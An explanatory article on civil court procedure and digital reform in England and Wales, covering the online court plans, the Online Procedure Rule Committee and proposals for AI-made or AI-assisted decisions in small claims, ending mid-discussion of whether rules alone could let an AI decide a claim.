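# Digital civil justice reform in England and Wales and proposals for AI-made decisions

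## How civil disputes are decided in England and Wales

The civil courts of England and Wales deal with disputes between people, businesses and public bodies over matters such as debts, injuries, bad workmanship and the possession of homes. A human judge decides any dispute that the parties fight to the end. Since 2021 senior judges have publicly suggested that artificial intelligence (AI) might decide some disputes instead. No court in England and Wales uses AI to decide cases, and in October 2026 the judiciary ruled it out for now, so discussion of whether AI could do this, and what human check would remain, concerns proposals and predictions. The idea has arisen while the courts are moving civil disputes online. Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice until October 2026, promoted both that move and the idea of AI decisions.

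People use "AI judging" for two things. In a machine-made decision, an AI system decides the dispute without a human judge. In a machine-assisted decision, a human judge decides and is responsible for the result, but AI has helped to prepare it with a summary of the papers, legal research, a draft or even a recommended outcome. The difference between the two can be small. A judge who signs an AI's draft after a minute's reading is responsible for it but may hardly have decided anything, because people tend to accept a machine's answer without adequate checking (automation bias). Human review is a broader term for any check by a person on an AI's decision, before the court issues it or afterwards, on request or on appeal.

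### One unpaid invoice

Suppose a joiner fits a counter and shelves in a café and invoices the owner for £4,200. The owner thinks the work is poor and pays nothing. The joiner writes to demand the money. This is the pre-action stage, before any court is involved. If that fails, the joiner fills in a claim form, on paper or online, pays a fee and becomes the claimant. Nearly all money claims start in one office, the Civil National Business Centre, which handled 99% of them in the last quarter of 2025, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Civil Justice Statistics Quarterly* (2026).

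The owner, now the defendant, receives the claim with a response pack and has 14 days to respond. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Civil courts* (2025), the defendant can do nothing, pay all or part of the sum, admit the debt and ask for time to pay, or dispute it.

If the owner disputes the claim, both sides give the court more information about it. Because the claim is worth less than £10,000, they go to mediation, where a neutral person tries to help them settle but has no power to decide the case. Most do not settle there. His Majesty's Courts and Tribunals Service (HMCTS, 2026), which runs the courts, reported 10,001 small claims mediations in July 2026, of which 2,663 (26.6%) ended in settlement.

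A judge then allocates the case to one of four tracks, which differ in how much procedure they involve. The small claims track takes most disputes worth up to £10,000, the fast track those up to £25,000 and the intermediate track those up to £100,000. Larger or more complicated cases go to the multi-track. Of the money and damages claims that judges allocated in the last quarter of 2025, 67% went to the small claims track, and the joiner's claim would go there too.

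A district judge, the rank of judge who hears most smaller civil cases, conducts the hearing, which is fairly informal. The strict rules of evidence do not apply, and the judge may do much of the questioning. The loser does not normally pay for the winner's lawyers, which is one reason many people come without any. The judge has to work out what the two agreed, perhaps from a handful of text messages, whether the work fell short of it, and if so, how much to take off the price. The joiner has to show that the owner more likely than not owes the money. The outcome may depend largely on which of them the judge believes. At the end the judge usually announces the decision with brief reasons and, if the joiner wins, orders the owner to pay.

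If the owner still refuses to pay after the order, the joiner has to go back to the court to enforce it, for instance with a warrant that lets bailiffs take goods. The county courts issued 194,000 warrants of all kinds in 2025. Deciding cases faster, with or without AI, would leave enforcement as slow as it is now.

### Appeals

With a few exceptions, such as orders that send someone to prison, a party who loses a civil case in the court of first instance (the first court to decide it) needs a judge's permission to appeal. According to the Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), a charity that publishes guidance for advisers, the loser can ask the district judge for permission aloud at the end of the hearing. If the district judge refuses, or if nobody asked, the loser can ask a circuit judge, the next rank up, in the notice of appeal. Either judge may give permission only if the appeal has a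 real prospect of success or there is some other compelling reason to hear it.

Under the Civil Procedure Rules, the general rules for civil cases, the appeal itself succeeds if the decision was wrong, or if it was unjust because of a serious procedural or other irregularity. The guide from Advicenow, a website for people who have to deal with legal problems themselves, says that it is not enough to disagree with the judge or to think that the judge believed the wrong person. Evidence that a party forgot to bring does not count as new. CPAG advises appealing on a point of law. A finding of fact can also be wrong in the required sense if the evidence could not reasonably support it, but such appeals rarely succeed. A café owner who thinks the judge was too kind about the shelves therefore has almost no chance, but one whom the judge refused to hear has a good chance.

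Only the Court of Appeal can give permission for a second appeal, and *Part 52 Appeals* (2024), the part of the Civil Procedure Rules that governs appeals, sets a stricter test than for a first appeal. The appeal must have a real prospect of success and raise an important point of principle or practice, unless there is some other compelling reason to hear it. A minor dispute, such as one about shelves, will hardly ever meet this test.

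These limits matter if an appeal to a judge is meant to be the human check on an AI's decision. On the ordinary grounds, the appeal judge would look for errors in what the AI had done and would seldom reopen its findings of fact. A person who wanted a human to hear the whole case would need a different kind of appeal.

### Judgment by default

If the café's owner had ignored the claim form, there would have been no mediation or hearing. Once the time for a response runs out, the claimant can ask for a default judgment. For a fixed sum like the joiner's, the court enters the judgment as a clerical step, without a judge considering the merits, so the owner would have owed the full £4,200 under a court order even with a perfect defence.

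A defendant can apply to have a default judgment set aside, or cancelled. Under Part 13 of the Civil Procedure Rules, the court must set aside a judgment that the claimant obtained wrongly, for example before the deadline had passed. It may set aside any other default judgment if the defendant has a real prospect of defending the claim or there is some other good reason, and it considers how promptly the defendant applied.

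Default judgments made up 94% of the 368,000 judgments that the county courts issued between April and June 2026, the Law Gazette (2026) reported. The share was the same in the last quarter of 2025, when another 3% of judgments rested on the defendant's admission. The remaining 3% or so included every case that a judge decided after a trial.

A default judgment does not involve deciding a dispute, so it is neither machine-made nor machine-assisted, even where software does the processing. The courts already make binding orders this way, 1,118,000 of them in 2025, without a judge considering who is right. Default judgments are a weak precedent for AI decisions, however, because a defendant can prevent one by sending back a form. It is hard to tell how easy that is in practice, because the statistics do not separate defendants who stay silent because they owe the money from those who never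 saw the letter or did not understand it.

### Volumes and delays

The official figures for April to June 2026 came out on 3 September 2026, along with an updated version of the Ministry of Justice's *Civil Data Visualisation Tool* (2026), which breaks the numbers down by court. Rose (2026), in *Record number of claims lodged at the county court*, reported the highest number of new claims in any quarter since the ministry's quarterly series began in 2009. The table also includes the share of cases with lawyers on both sides, taken from the bulletin for late 2025.

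| Measure | Figure | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Claims issued | 571,250 | April to June 2026 |
| Claims defended | 82,000 | April to June 2026 |
| Claims that went to trial | 12,000 | April to June 2026 |
| Median time from issue to trial, small claims | 41 weeks | April to June 2026 |
| Median time from issue to trial, other tracks | 55.9 weeks | April to June 2026 |
| Defended claims with lawyers on both sides | 39% | October to December 2025 |

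Defendants disputed about 14 claims for every 100 issued, the same ratio as in 2025 as a whole. The ratio is approximate because some defences answer claims from the previous quarter. About 3% of cases end at a final hearing, according to a written answer by the justice minister Sarah Sackman on 20 April 2026, reprinted in Parallel Parliament's *County Courts* (2026). The courts held 9,600 small claims trials in the last quarter of 2025, a rate of a little under 40,000 a year. If AI decided cases like the joiner's, it could replace roughly that many hearings.

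Claimants issued 1,938,000 claims in 2025, almost exactly as many as in 2000. The annual total was above two million in 2006 and from 2017 to 2019. Trials fell from 71,233 in 2000 to 54,000 in 2025. The latest increase in claims is mostly in money and damages claims, which made up 91% of the total. The Ministry of Justice thinks that claims over parking on private land are the likely cause. Claims for less than £500 rose by 21% in a year, to 245,000. The remaining 9% include possession claims, in which a landlord or lender asks the court to order an occupier out of a home or other property.

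On the larger tracks, the median wait in April to June 2026 was 6.1 weeks shorter than a year before. The median wait for small claims, however, has risen. It went from 36.1 weeks in the last quarter of 2025 to 37.6 in the next, according to Legal Futures' *County court delays continue to fall, figures show* (2026), and then to 41. Monthly HMCTS data suggest that the rise may have stopped, with a mean wait of 48.8 weeks in May and 47.4 in July. The mean gives more weight to very long waits. By that measure, both small claims and other claims still took around nine weeks longer in the spring of 2026 than at the end of 2019, before the pandemic.

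Even the improvement is hard to interpret. The Law Gazette (2026), reporting on the late 2025 figures, noted that most judgments were default judgments, which courts can handle more quickly, and that money claims tend to be easier to dispose of. Default judgments can explain only a little of the improvement, because the ministry's average wait covers only cases that reach trial, though they might shorten that wait by freeing staff. Sackman answered in April that the government holds no data on the County Court's outstanding caseload, so anyone who argues that AI would clear a backlog has no official figure to start from.

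An AI decision-maker would often deal with litigants in person, who conduct their cases without a lawyer. In these courts they are far more often defendants than claimants. Of the claims that defendants disputed in late 2025, 41% had a lawyer only for the claimant, 3% only for the defendant, and 17% for neither side. Both sides had lawyers in 25% of defended money claims, like the joiner's, compared with 87% of defended damages claims, which are often about injuries.

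### Who makes the rules

Parliament leaves the detailed rules of this procedure to the Civil Procedure Rule Committee, which consists of judges, lawyers and people with experience of advice and consumer work. The committee makes the Civil Procedure Rules, which need a minister's approval. Practice directions supplement the rules with more detailed instructions and are easier to change. For example, the Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 52A* supplements the rules on appeals and covers which court hears them. Online proceedings now have a separate rule-maker, the Online Procedure Rule Committee, which Parliament created in 2022.

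The Master of the Rolls is Head of Civil Justice and advises on how the system should develop. The office goes back at least to the 13th century, and its holder is the second most senior judge in England and Wales, after the Lady Chief Justice, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Master of the Rolls announces forthcoming retirement from the judiciary* (2026). The Master of the Rolls is also President of the Civil Division of the Court of Appeal and organises the work of its judges. The role includes chairing the Civil Procedure Rule Committee and the Civil Justice Council, an advisory body, according to Solicitor News' *Lord Justice Birss appointed as next Master of the Rolls*.

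Sir Geoffrey Vos became Master of the Rolls in 2021 and retired at the end of October 2026. His successor, Sir Colin Birss, had been Chancellor of the High Court, Deputy Head of Civil Justice and the judiciary's lead judge for AI, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Sir Colin Birss appointed Master of the Rolls*. A Master of the Rolls has considerable influence over procedure but cannot change it alone. A speech in favour of AI decisions, even from the head of civil justice, does not change how a district judge must deal with the joiner's claim. That would require new rules and very probably an Act of Parliament.

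## The plan for an online court, 2015 to 2021

In 2014 a claimant could already start a money claim on a government website, but disputed claims usually ended up on paper before a judge in a courtroom. In April of that year the Civil Justice Council asked a group to consider whether people could resolve civil disputes worth less than £25,000 online. Richard Susskind, a professor who advised the Lord Chief Justice on technology, chaired the group. Its report, *Online Dispute Resolution for Low Value Civil Claims* (2015), argued that the courts were too slow, costly and complicated for small claims, and that computerising the existing procedure would help little. It asked whether a court is "a service or a place" and proposed a new internet-based court with three tiers.

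Tier One would be a free website where people could work out what kind of legal problem they had, what their rights were and what they could do about it. The group hoped many disputes would end there. In Tier Two, trained facilitators would read both sides' papers and try to help them settle online or by telephone, and software would handle some of the negotiation. The group took this idea partly from the Financial Ombudsman Service, which handles complaints against financial firms and whose adjudicators dealt with 90% of the workload, leaving the rest to ombudsmen. Judges would decide the remaining cases in Tier Three, mostly from electronic documents. Their decisions would bind the parties, with the usual rights of appeal, and they could send a case to an ordinary court if, for example, it depended on whether a witness was telling the truth.

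The group's most striking example was eBay, where traders resolved about 60 million disagreements a year online. eBay's staff apply the company's own guarantee to a narrow range of complaints, so the example is not a close parallel to a dispute like the joiner's. The group admitted that it could not yet make a full business case. It still expected a pilot in 2015-16 and a full launch in 2017, according to Local Government Lawyer's *CJC report calls for online dispute resolution system*.

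The group also expected that in the 2020s AI would diagnose users' legal problems in Tier One and run some negotiations in Tier Two without human help. In Tier Three it would act as an "intelligent assistant" to judges, suggesting possible decisions and lines of reasoning. The group's working papers also covered systems that make decisions themselves, but the group did not anticipate, "at least for the purposes of this report", that AI would replace judges.

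### Briggs's diagnosis and design

Meanwhile, Lord Justice Briggs, a Court of Appeal judge, was reviewing the structure of the civil courts at the request of the Lord Chief Justice and the Master of the Rolls. He took up the three-tier idea in an interim report, and Susskind's group welcomed his version in the Civil Justice Council's *CJC ODR Group Response* (2016). He published his final report in July 2016.

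*Civil Courts Structure Review* (Briggs, 2016) concluded that the worst weakness of the civil courts was their failure to give ordinary people and small businesses reasonable access to justice for small and moderate claims. Lawyers cost too much for the sums at stake, a losing party might have to pay the other side's lawyers too, and people without a lawyer had to cope with a procedure that lawyers had designed for themselves. At most of his meetings, Briggs asked whether anyone would advise a friend without legal training to go to court over £25,000 or less, excluding personal injury claims. More than 1,000 people attended the meetings, and he could not recall one who said yes.

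Briggs called this survey "rough and ready". He mostly asked lawyers, judges and advisers, not people who had been through a case. He heard that litigants were generally satisfied with small claims hearings. His criticism therefore applied most strongly to claims above £10,000, for which the procedure is more formal and the loser usually pays costs.

Briggs kept the online court's limit at £25,000. The Law Society and others wanted £10,000, the campaign group Justice thought £25,000 too low, and TheCityUK, which represents the financial industry, suggested £250,000. Briggs reasoned that a court for claims up to £10,000 would replace only the part of the system that already worked fairly well for litigants in person, though he accepted that £10,000 might be a sensible first step. The court would take only claims for money, and he excluded personal injury and professional negligence. Almost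 everyone he consulted also wanted to exclude claims for possession of homes, and he agreed.

A case would go through up to three stages:

1. Automated triage: software would ask a litigant without a lawyer a series of questions, turn the answers into a claim or defence that the court could deal with, and collect the documents.
2. Conciliation: a member of the court's staff would help the parties find a way to settle, by telephone mediation or some other method.
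3. Decision: a judge would decide the cases that did not settle, after a trial in person, a video or telephone hearing, or a reading of the papers.

Triage was the new part of Briggs's plan. The existing website gave claimants a blank box to fill in. Under the plan, the joiner might instead answer questions about what the café owner ordered, when they agreed the price and what the owner complained about, with each answer determining the next question. Specialists would have to work out which facts matter in law for each type of dispute, write the questions in ordinary language and revise them whenever the law changed. Briggs expected this to take much longer than the programming. Even Susskind's group asked whether the court could build the other stages first, but Briggs disagreed because he thought the court was worth having only if people could use it without paying for full legal representation.

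Some barristers objected that the online court would be second-class justice. Briggs replied that it would have the same judges as the County Court, that a judge would make every decision about the parties' substantive rights, and that it was unfair to compare it with a fully lawyered trial that most people could not afford. His answer was weaker on people who struggle with computers. He found no reliable estimate of how many there were, yet he wanted the court eventually to be compulsory, provided the government fully funded help for them. He also conceded that no similar court was operating anywhere. The nearest equivalent, the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia, was only just opening.

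### Decisions by court staff

Briggs wanted to give some of the judges' routine work to case officers, court employees who would manage cases and arrange conciliation in the online court. They would decide, for example, whether a case needed a hearing in person, but not who won. He recommended that they have a law degree or an equivalent qualification, and some practical experience. HMCTS would employ them, but they would answer to the Lord Chief Justice, so that ministers could not press them to choose the cheapest procedure. They would work alongside a supervising judge, ideally in the same office, and refer difficult decisions to the judge.

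A party who disliked a case officer's decision would have an unqualified right to have a judge consider the matter afresh. This is much more generous than an appeal against a judge's decision, since the party would not need permission or have to show that the first decision was wrong. Briggs decided against a right of appeal partly because case officers would then have to write reasons for every decision, which would take too long, and he also rejected a more limited review. To prevent abuse, he suggested a tight deadline and perhaps a penalty. The judge would normally work from the documents without a hearing.

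If every party used the right to have a judge reconsider a case officer's decision, case officers would save no time. Briggs thought few would, and pointed to a pilot in Salford in which legal advisers had taken over some of the judges' functions. In its first six months, parties asked for reconsideration four times, and the judge upheld the adviser each time. Briggs acknowledged that most of that work was undisputed, so the pilot is weak evidence about contested decisions. People may also make few requests because they do not know about a right or do not think it worth using. The check would not have been fully independent either, since Briggs expected that the judge who supervised the case officer would usually do the reconsidering.

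Parliament enacted a weaker version in the Courts and Tribunals (Judiciary and Functions of Staff) Act 2018. Under the Act, rule-makers must consider giving parties a right to reconsideration by a judge and, if they decide against it, explain why to the Lord Chancellor, the minister responsible for the courts (Ministry of Justice, *Explanatory Notes*, 2018).

### Online Civil Money Claims

HMCTS developed Online Civil Money Claims, a website for claims in the existing County Court, instead of the separate court that Briggs had recommended. Briggs said in *AI and Civil Justice* (2026), a speech he gave as a Supreme Court judge, that the pilot began on 7 August 2017. The service opened to the public in March 2018 for claims for a specified sum of up to £10,000, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction update 111* (2019).

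A claimant such as the joiner makes a claim by filling in a series of online forms, and either pays the court fee or applies for help with it. The café owner can respond online. If the owner does not, the joiner can request a default judgment through the website. For defendants who cannot pay at once, the rules include a formula to estimate what they can afford. The Ministry of Justice's *174th PD making document* describes a repayment plan based on the result. The formula relates to how quickly someone pays and cannot be used to decide whether the shelves were badly made.

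If the owner disputes the debt and mediation fails, the case needs directions (instructions on how the parties should prepare for the hearing). A judge can give them after reading the digital file. In claims worth up to £1,000 a legal adviser can also do so, much as Briggs proposed for his case officers, but a judge still decides the case. Both sides can log in at any time to check its progress.

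Unrepresented claimants had issued more than 472,000 claims through the service by April 2025, according to the government's *Fact sheet* on it. The total for 2023 was 105,509, equivalent to about 5% of the claims the county courts received in 2025. Lawyers could use the service for claims up to £25,000 against other represented parties from May 2022, and against unrepresented defendants from November 2023. A separate lawyer-only portal for damages claims had opened in May 2021. Legal Futures' *Digital courts take next step forward with damages claims pilot* reported that the portal began with cases that had one claimant and one defendant because of what HMCTS called a technical constraint.

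The website has made the early stages faster. In 2023 it took 9.2 weeks on average to produce a directions order online and 29 weeks on paper, a saving of almost 20 weeks. But online cases took 44 weeks to reach a first hearing, against 53 for the others, a saving of only nine weeks. If the two sets of figures cover similar cases, online claimants lost about half of their early saving while waiting for a judge and a courtroom. Average satisfaction with the service was 95% among claimants and 66% among defendants.

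The government's list of the service's achievements includes nothing like the triage that Briggs considered essential, with separate questions for each type of dispute. The conciliation stage has come closer to his plan. Under a pilot set out in the Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 51ZE*, which runs from 22 May 2024 to 6 April 2027, the court automatically refers small claims to mediation. Previously, both parties generally had to agree to it.

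In 2023, users of the online service attended 10,250 mediation appointments, of which 48%, or about 4,900, ended in settlement. In July 2026, when referral was automatic, only about a quarter of all small claims mediations succeeded, but that month produced more than half as many settlements as the online service had in all of 2023. The 2026 figures include claims made on paper, so they are not strictly comparable with those for 2023. Even so, compulsion seems to bring in many people who will not settle, and also a good number who would not otherwise have tried mediation.

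### The cost and results of the reform programme

Online Civil Money Claims was one project in a much larger programme that HMCTS launched in 2016 to modernise the civil, criminal and family courts and the tribunals. HMCTS originally expected that by March 2023 it would employ 5,000 fewer full-time staff, take 2.4 million cases a year out of physical courtrooms and cut annual spending by £265 million, according to the National Audit Office's *Early progress in transforming courts and tribunals*. The office found that the programme was already behind schedule.

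By the time the auditors reported again in 2019, HMCTS had cancelled two projects and moved the end date to December 2023, three years later than first planned. It had also closed 127 courts and tribunals since 2015, as Scottish Legal News' *Savings of HMCTS court reforms drop by £172m as delays continue* noted. It postponed further closures because the work to move hearings out of courtrooms was late.

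The fullest audit is the National Audit Office's *Progress on the courts and tribunals reform programme* (2023). By then HMCTS had spent £1.1 billion of its £1.3 billion budget and completed 24 of 44 projects, and some civil court reforms were still in development. It had raised the budget by about 10% in 2021, and attributed two-thirds of the increase to earlier underestimates of the cost and only 3% to the pandemic. It expected to save £2 billion over the programme's lifetime, £310 million less than it had forecast in 2019.

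HMCTS could not show that the reforms had produced even the savings it claimed, because it could not separate their effect from other factors. In April to June 2022, resolving a case in the services it had fully or partly reformed cost between 19% and 146% more than planned, and in many services it cost more than before the reforms. These figures do not prove that online justice costs more, because HMCTS was running half-finished systems while courts were recovering from the pandemic.

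The auditors were most worried about the common platform, a case management system for the criminal courts. HMCTS decided to introduce it nationally after only partly evaluating one of the courts that had tried it first. In September 2022 HMCTS found that the system had failed to tell other agencies what they needed to do in about 3,000 cases. As a result, 35 people did not get the electronic tags they were required to wear.

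The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee followed up the audit in 2023. The UK government confirmed in its response that only £120 million of funding remained at the end of 2022, because HMCTS could not keep money it had left unspent in earlier years. It added that its savings forecast did not account for a recent reset of the programme.

Two years later, the Justice Committee's *Work of the County Court* (2025) examined the programme's effect on civil cases. The MPs called the court dysfunctional and concluded that the programme had been over-ambitious and had under-delivered. Local Government Lawyer's *Root and branch review urgently needed to fix delays* reported that staff were left with incompatible computer systems and old paper-based practices. People who tried to contact a court often got no reply. Small claims were taking almost 50 weeks on average to reach trial and larger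 claims nearly 75, according to New Law Journal's *Rat infestations, incompatible IT & lengthy delays* (2025). These figures are means, so they are not comparable with the medians for 2026.

Besides computer problems, the committee found chronic underfunding, difficulty recruiting staff, and buildings with leaking roofs and rats. It recommended that HMCTS design future digital reforms with the people who use them and introduce them nationally only once they had proved reliable, according to Civil Litigation Brief's *The current state of the county court* (2025). That would be a sensible condition for AI too. The MPs also wanted a full review of the County Court to begin by spring 2026, but ministers refused in October 2025, as New Law Journal's *Full review of county court rejected* (2025) reported.

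### Pilot rules and lost bills

Briggs had wanted a new committee, including technical experts as well as judges and lawyers, to write simple rules for the online court. The government agreed, and in February 2017 it introduced the Prisons and Courts Bill, which would have created one. The bill fell two months later when Parliament dissolved for a general election. Ministers put the provisions on court staff into the 2018 Act and tried again in 2019 with the Courts and Tribunals (Online Procedure) Bill. It passed the House of Lords but fell that autumn, when the parliamentary session ended before the Commons had passed it.

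The online services needed rules even as successive bills lapsed. The Civil Procedure Rules allow pilot schemes under temporary practice directions, which can override the ordinary rules, and judges and officials used such pilots for a series of digital services. One practice direction, PD 51R, governed Online Civil Money Claims. The ministry amended it several times, including in September 2019 and May 2021, and was still changing it in November 2024, more than seven years after the pilot began.

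Briggs gave a more extreme example in his 2026 speech. In 2015 the courts in the Rolls Building in London, which deal with business and property disputes, introduced an electronic filing system called CE-File. Its practice direction, PD 51O, was "drafted in a hurry", in Sir Colin Birss's words. As other courts adopted the system, the same text applied to them, and nobody corrected its drafting errors until 2025, by which time the pilot had lasted almost ten years.

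Sir Terence Etherton, who preceded Vos as Master of the Rolls, pointed out in 2019 that a practice direction, unlike a rule change, does not have to go before Parliament. This simpler route helps when programmers are still building the system that the rules describe. Briggs accepted this and praised the people who had drafted the pilots under pressure, but he complained that the work had no governing principles. Each new piece of software prompted new instructions, and private working groups discussed what the changes were for, when he thought rule-making ought to be public. He thought the courts were in danger of doing the same with AI. The Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022 provided for a committee to make online rules, six years after his report.

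## The 2022 Act and the Online Procedure Rule Committee

Parliament passed the *Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022* in April 2022. Sections 19 to 33 revived the plan that had failed with the bills of 2017 and 2019. They created the Online Procedure Rule Committee to make Online Procedure Rules for the civil and family courts and for tribunals, which decide disputes in particular fields such as employment. Most of the Act concerns other subjects, including judicial review and criminal procedure.

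### What the rules may cover

Online Procedure Rules must require people to start a case, or some part of it, electronically. They may require the parties to carry on the case and attend hearings electronically, and may provide for electronic means of disposing of (ending) the case. Otherwise they govern "the practice and procedure to be followed" in the cases they apply to.

Under section 19(8), rules may let a case reach its "final determination" electronically because of something the parties did, or failed to do, online. For example, the website could enter default judgment for the joiner as soon as the café owner missed the deadline.

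The committee must use its powers with the aim of making procedure accessible and fair, keeping the rules simple and simply expressed, enabling people to resolve disputes quickly and efficiently, and ensuring that the rules "support the use of innovative methods of resolving disputes". The Civil Procedure Rule Committee has similar duties but no duty to support innovation.

The committee can adopt the other committees' rules, with changes. It can also send a case to a different court or tribunal from the usual one, or bring related cases together in one place, which could help landlords and tenants whose disputes fall partly to the County Court and partly to a tribunal. But it cannot send a case to a body that the law has not established as a court or tribunal. This appears to stop it from creating its own AI court or handing claims to a technology company, so an AI would have to decide claims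 in the name of an existing court.

Rules may also cover the pre-action stage. Under section 24, they can let a website that helps people settle disputes pass information to the court, and let the court take into account, "for any purpose", what a party did or failed to do there. They can limit this to services that are certified or on a published list. The section does not exclude services that use AI, so the committee could allow a judge to hold it against the café owner that he ignored an AI's suggested settlement, although the suggestion would not bind him.

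### Paper and help

A person without a lawyer can always choose paper instead of a website and does not have to show any difficulty with computers. Ministers added this option to the 2019 bill at its last stage in the House of Lords, as Legal Futures' *Government ensures paper-based access to online courts* reported, and it carried over into the 2022 Act. If the rules require a party to attend a hearing electronically, the court must have the power to let that party attend another way.

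The duty to help people who struggle with computers is weaker. The Lord Chancellor must arrange whatever support they consider "appropriate and proportionate". Briggs had wanted the government to fund this help fully before going online became compulsory.

The Online Procedure Rule Committee's *Minutes of meeting on 17 November 2025* (2025) record its decision that there should be no separate track for people who do not use computers. Court staff would enter the contents of their forms into the digital system and keep copies in case someone questioned the data entry. The right to use paper therefore lets a person choose how to communicate with the court, but does not entitle them to have a human deal with the case. If an AI ever decided claims on the digital system, it would decide the paper ones too, unless new rules prevented it.

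### Ministers, judges and Parliament

Online Procedure Rules can apply only to the kinds of proceedings that the Lord Chancellor has specified in regulations. The committee must consult before it makes rules, and at least half its members (three of six) must sign them if the chair is one of the signatories. The head of the judiciary, the Lord or Lady Chief Justice, has a veto over only some of the Lord Chancellor's powers.

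| Decision | Who takes it | Agreement or consultation | Parliament's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specify a kind of proceedings | Lord Chancellor | Chief Justice must agree for courts, Senior President of Tribunals for tribunals | Both Houses must approve |
| Make rules | The committee | Lord Chancellor can refuse, with written reasons | Either House can annul |
| Tell the committee to make rules for a stated purpose | Lord Chancellor | None | None, until the committee makes the rules |
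| Amend other laws to make way for the rules | Lord Chancellor | Must consult the Chief Justice and the Senior President | Both Houses must approve changes to Acts; either House can annul others |
| Change the committee's membership | Lord Chancellor | Both senior judges must agree | Either House can annul |

Legal Futures' *Peers back greater role for Lord Chief in online court rules* describes how ministers agreed to the veto over which cases go online during the debates on the 2019 bill, after first offering only consultation. The peers, led by the former Lord Chief Justice Lord Judge, also wanted a veto over the power to tell the committee what its rules must achieve. They won the vote, but MPs reversed it after the justice minister Paul Maynard argued that a veto would "fetter" the government's ability to carry out its policy, according to Legal Futures' *MPs restrict role of Lord Chief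 in setting online court rules*. The 2022 Act has no veto over that power.

A minister who wanted AI to decide small claims could therefore tell the committee to make rules for that purpose. The committee would choose which rules were necessary, but it could make only rules within its legal powers. So the extent of those powers matters even if the committee does not want to test their limits.

With the Chief Justice's agreement, ministers can also let the person who starts a case choose between the Online Procedure Rules and the ordinary ones. The Act gives the defendant no such choice, so an opt-in scheme on this model would let the claimant choose for both sides.

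### The members and the chair

The Chief Justice appoints three judges to the committee. The Lord Chancellor appoints a lawyer, someone who knows the lay advice sector and someone who knows how people use internet portals. The Act does not require any member to know about AI, and the committee noted in June 2026 that it might need expert help with the subject.

The government launched the committee on 12 June 2023, with a remit that also included data and behavioural standards for online dispute resolution before a case reaches court, according to the Ministry of Justice's *New Online Procedure Rule Committee launched* (2023). New Law Journal's *Online Procedure Rule Committee launched* (2023) reported the justice minister Lord Bellamy as saying that digital court processes needed "rules more suited to evolving technologies". The members first met on 26 June, two days before the sections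 that set up the committee came into force.

In June 2023, the committee's three judicial members were Vos, Sir Andrew McFarlane, who headed the family courts, and Sir Keith Lindblom, who headed the tribunals (Online Procedure Rule Committee, *Minutes of meeting 26 June*, 2023). Sir Stephen Cobb and Sir James Dingemans have since replaced McFarlane and Lindblom. The other three members are still Sarah Stephens for the advice sector, Gerard Boyers for technology and the solicitor Brett Dixon. Dixon was due to become president of the Law Society in October 2026 (Hilborne, *First pilots under Online Procedure Rules go live*, 2026).

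The Online Procedure Rule Committee has six members, too few to do its work alone. According to its *Minutes of meeting on 17 June 2026* (2026), five members attended, along with more than 20 other people, mostly officials from the ministry, HMCTS and the judiciary's own office. In 2022 Birss had said the committee would prevent coders from in effect governing digital justice, according to Legal Futures' *Online rule committee will be catalyst for digital justice, says Birss*. At the June meeting the members applied that idea to the online service for possession claims. They noted that the design of a screen cannot make rules, and decided that any substantive procedural change to the screens would need the committee's approval through a working group. The service has around 30 screens, so people can read them all. An AI that wrote a different answer in every case would be much harder to supervise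 this way.

Vos chaired the committee until he retired. The chair does not pass automatically to the next Master of the Rolls, because the Act lets the Chief Justice choose any of the three judges. When Birss's appointment was announced, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary wrote only that the Master of the Rolls "may also" chair the committee. According to the Online Procedure Rule Committee's *About us* page, the Master of the Rolls does chair it, and *Colin Birss takes on further administrative duties* (King, 2026) lists it among his new duties. Birss was due to take office in November (Rose, 2026, *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*). He has very probably chaired the committee since then, but the judiciary does not seem to have announced it separately.

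### The first specified proceedings

The committee had no power to make rules for almost two years after its launch, because no minister had specified any proceedings. MPs debated draft regulations on 17 March 2025, as recorded in Hansard's *Draft Online Procedure Rules (Specified Proceedings) Regulations 2025* (2025), and Parliament had finished with them three days later. Sackman signed *The Online Procedure Rules (Specified Proceedings) Regulations 2025* on 29 April, and they came into force the next day. They cover four kinds of proceedings:

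- civil proceedings in relation to property
- property proceedings in the First-tier Tribunal
- property proceedings in the Upper Tribunal, which hears appeals from the First-tier Tribunal
- family proceedings for a financial remedy, for example when a couple divorce

Vos described this as the first time one rule committee could make rules across the civil courts, family courts and tribunals, according to the Civil Procedure Rule Committee's *CPRC mins 9 May 2025* (2025). The Online Procedure Rule Committee used the power to make its first rules, which came into force on 7 September 2026.

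The regulations left out the two largest online civil services, for money claims and for damages claims. Both ran under pilot practice directions that were due to expire in October 2026. In November 2025 the committee was waiting for Sackman to agree in principle that it could take over their rules, along with those for employment tribunals. The Online Procedure Rule Committee's *Minutes of meeting on 16 February 2026* (2026) record that the committee discussed draft regulations and asked for wording that would cover all claims on both platforms, so that its powers would extend to any new kinds of case the services might later handle.

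However, the Civil Procedure Rule Committee's *CPRC 8 May 2026 minutes* (2026) gave the timing of the change only as "in time". UK Parliament's *Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022 Work packageable things* lists no second set of such regulations, although it includes the rules that ministers planned to lay at the end of June 2026. At that point the committee still could not make rules for the joiner's claim, or for most of the small money disputes that people usually have in mind when they discuss AI decisions.

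### What Parliament said about automated decisions

Automated decisions came up during the bill's passage, but in connection with crime. Section 3 of the Act allows a person who pleads guilty online to certain minor offences to accept a conviction and a fixed penalty without a magistrate. In Parallel Parliament's *Judicial Review and Courts Bill Debate* (2022), the barrister and peer Lord Pannick pointed out that the Lord Chancellor alone would choose those offences, but would need the Lord Chief Justice's agreement to choose which civil cases went online.

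In November 2021 the Labour MP Alex Cunningham told a Commons committee that rules made under the bill's civil clauses could require the parties to have a case disposed of electronically, according to Parallel Parliament's *Judicial Review and Courts Bill (Eighth sitting) Debate* (2021). The minister replied by discussing how people could take part in hearings by non-electronic means. ChatGPT was not released until a year later, and there is little sign that members of either House were considering the use of AI to decide disputed claims.

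### Could rules alone let an AI decide a claim?

If ministers extended the committee's powers to money claims, the committee might make a rule that an AI will decide disputes worth less than £1,000 and that its decisions will be judgments of the County Court. The committee has not tried this, and no court has ruled on whether such a rule would be lawful, so any answer is an argument about how judges would read the 2022 Act alongside older statutes. Vos thought legislation would be necessary.

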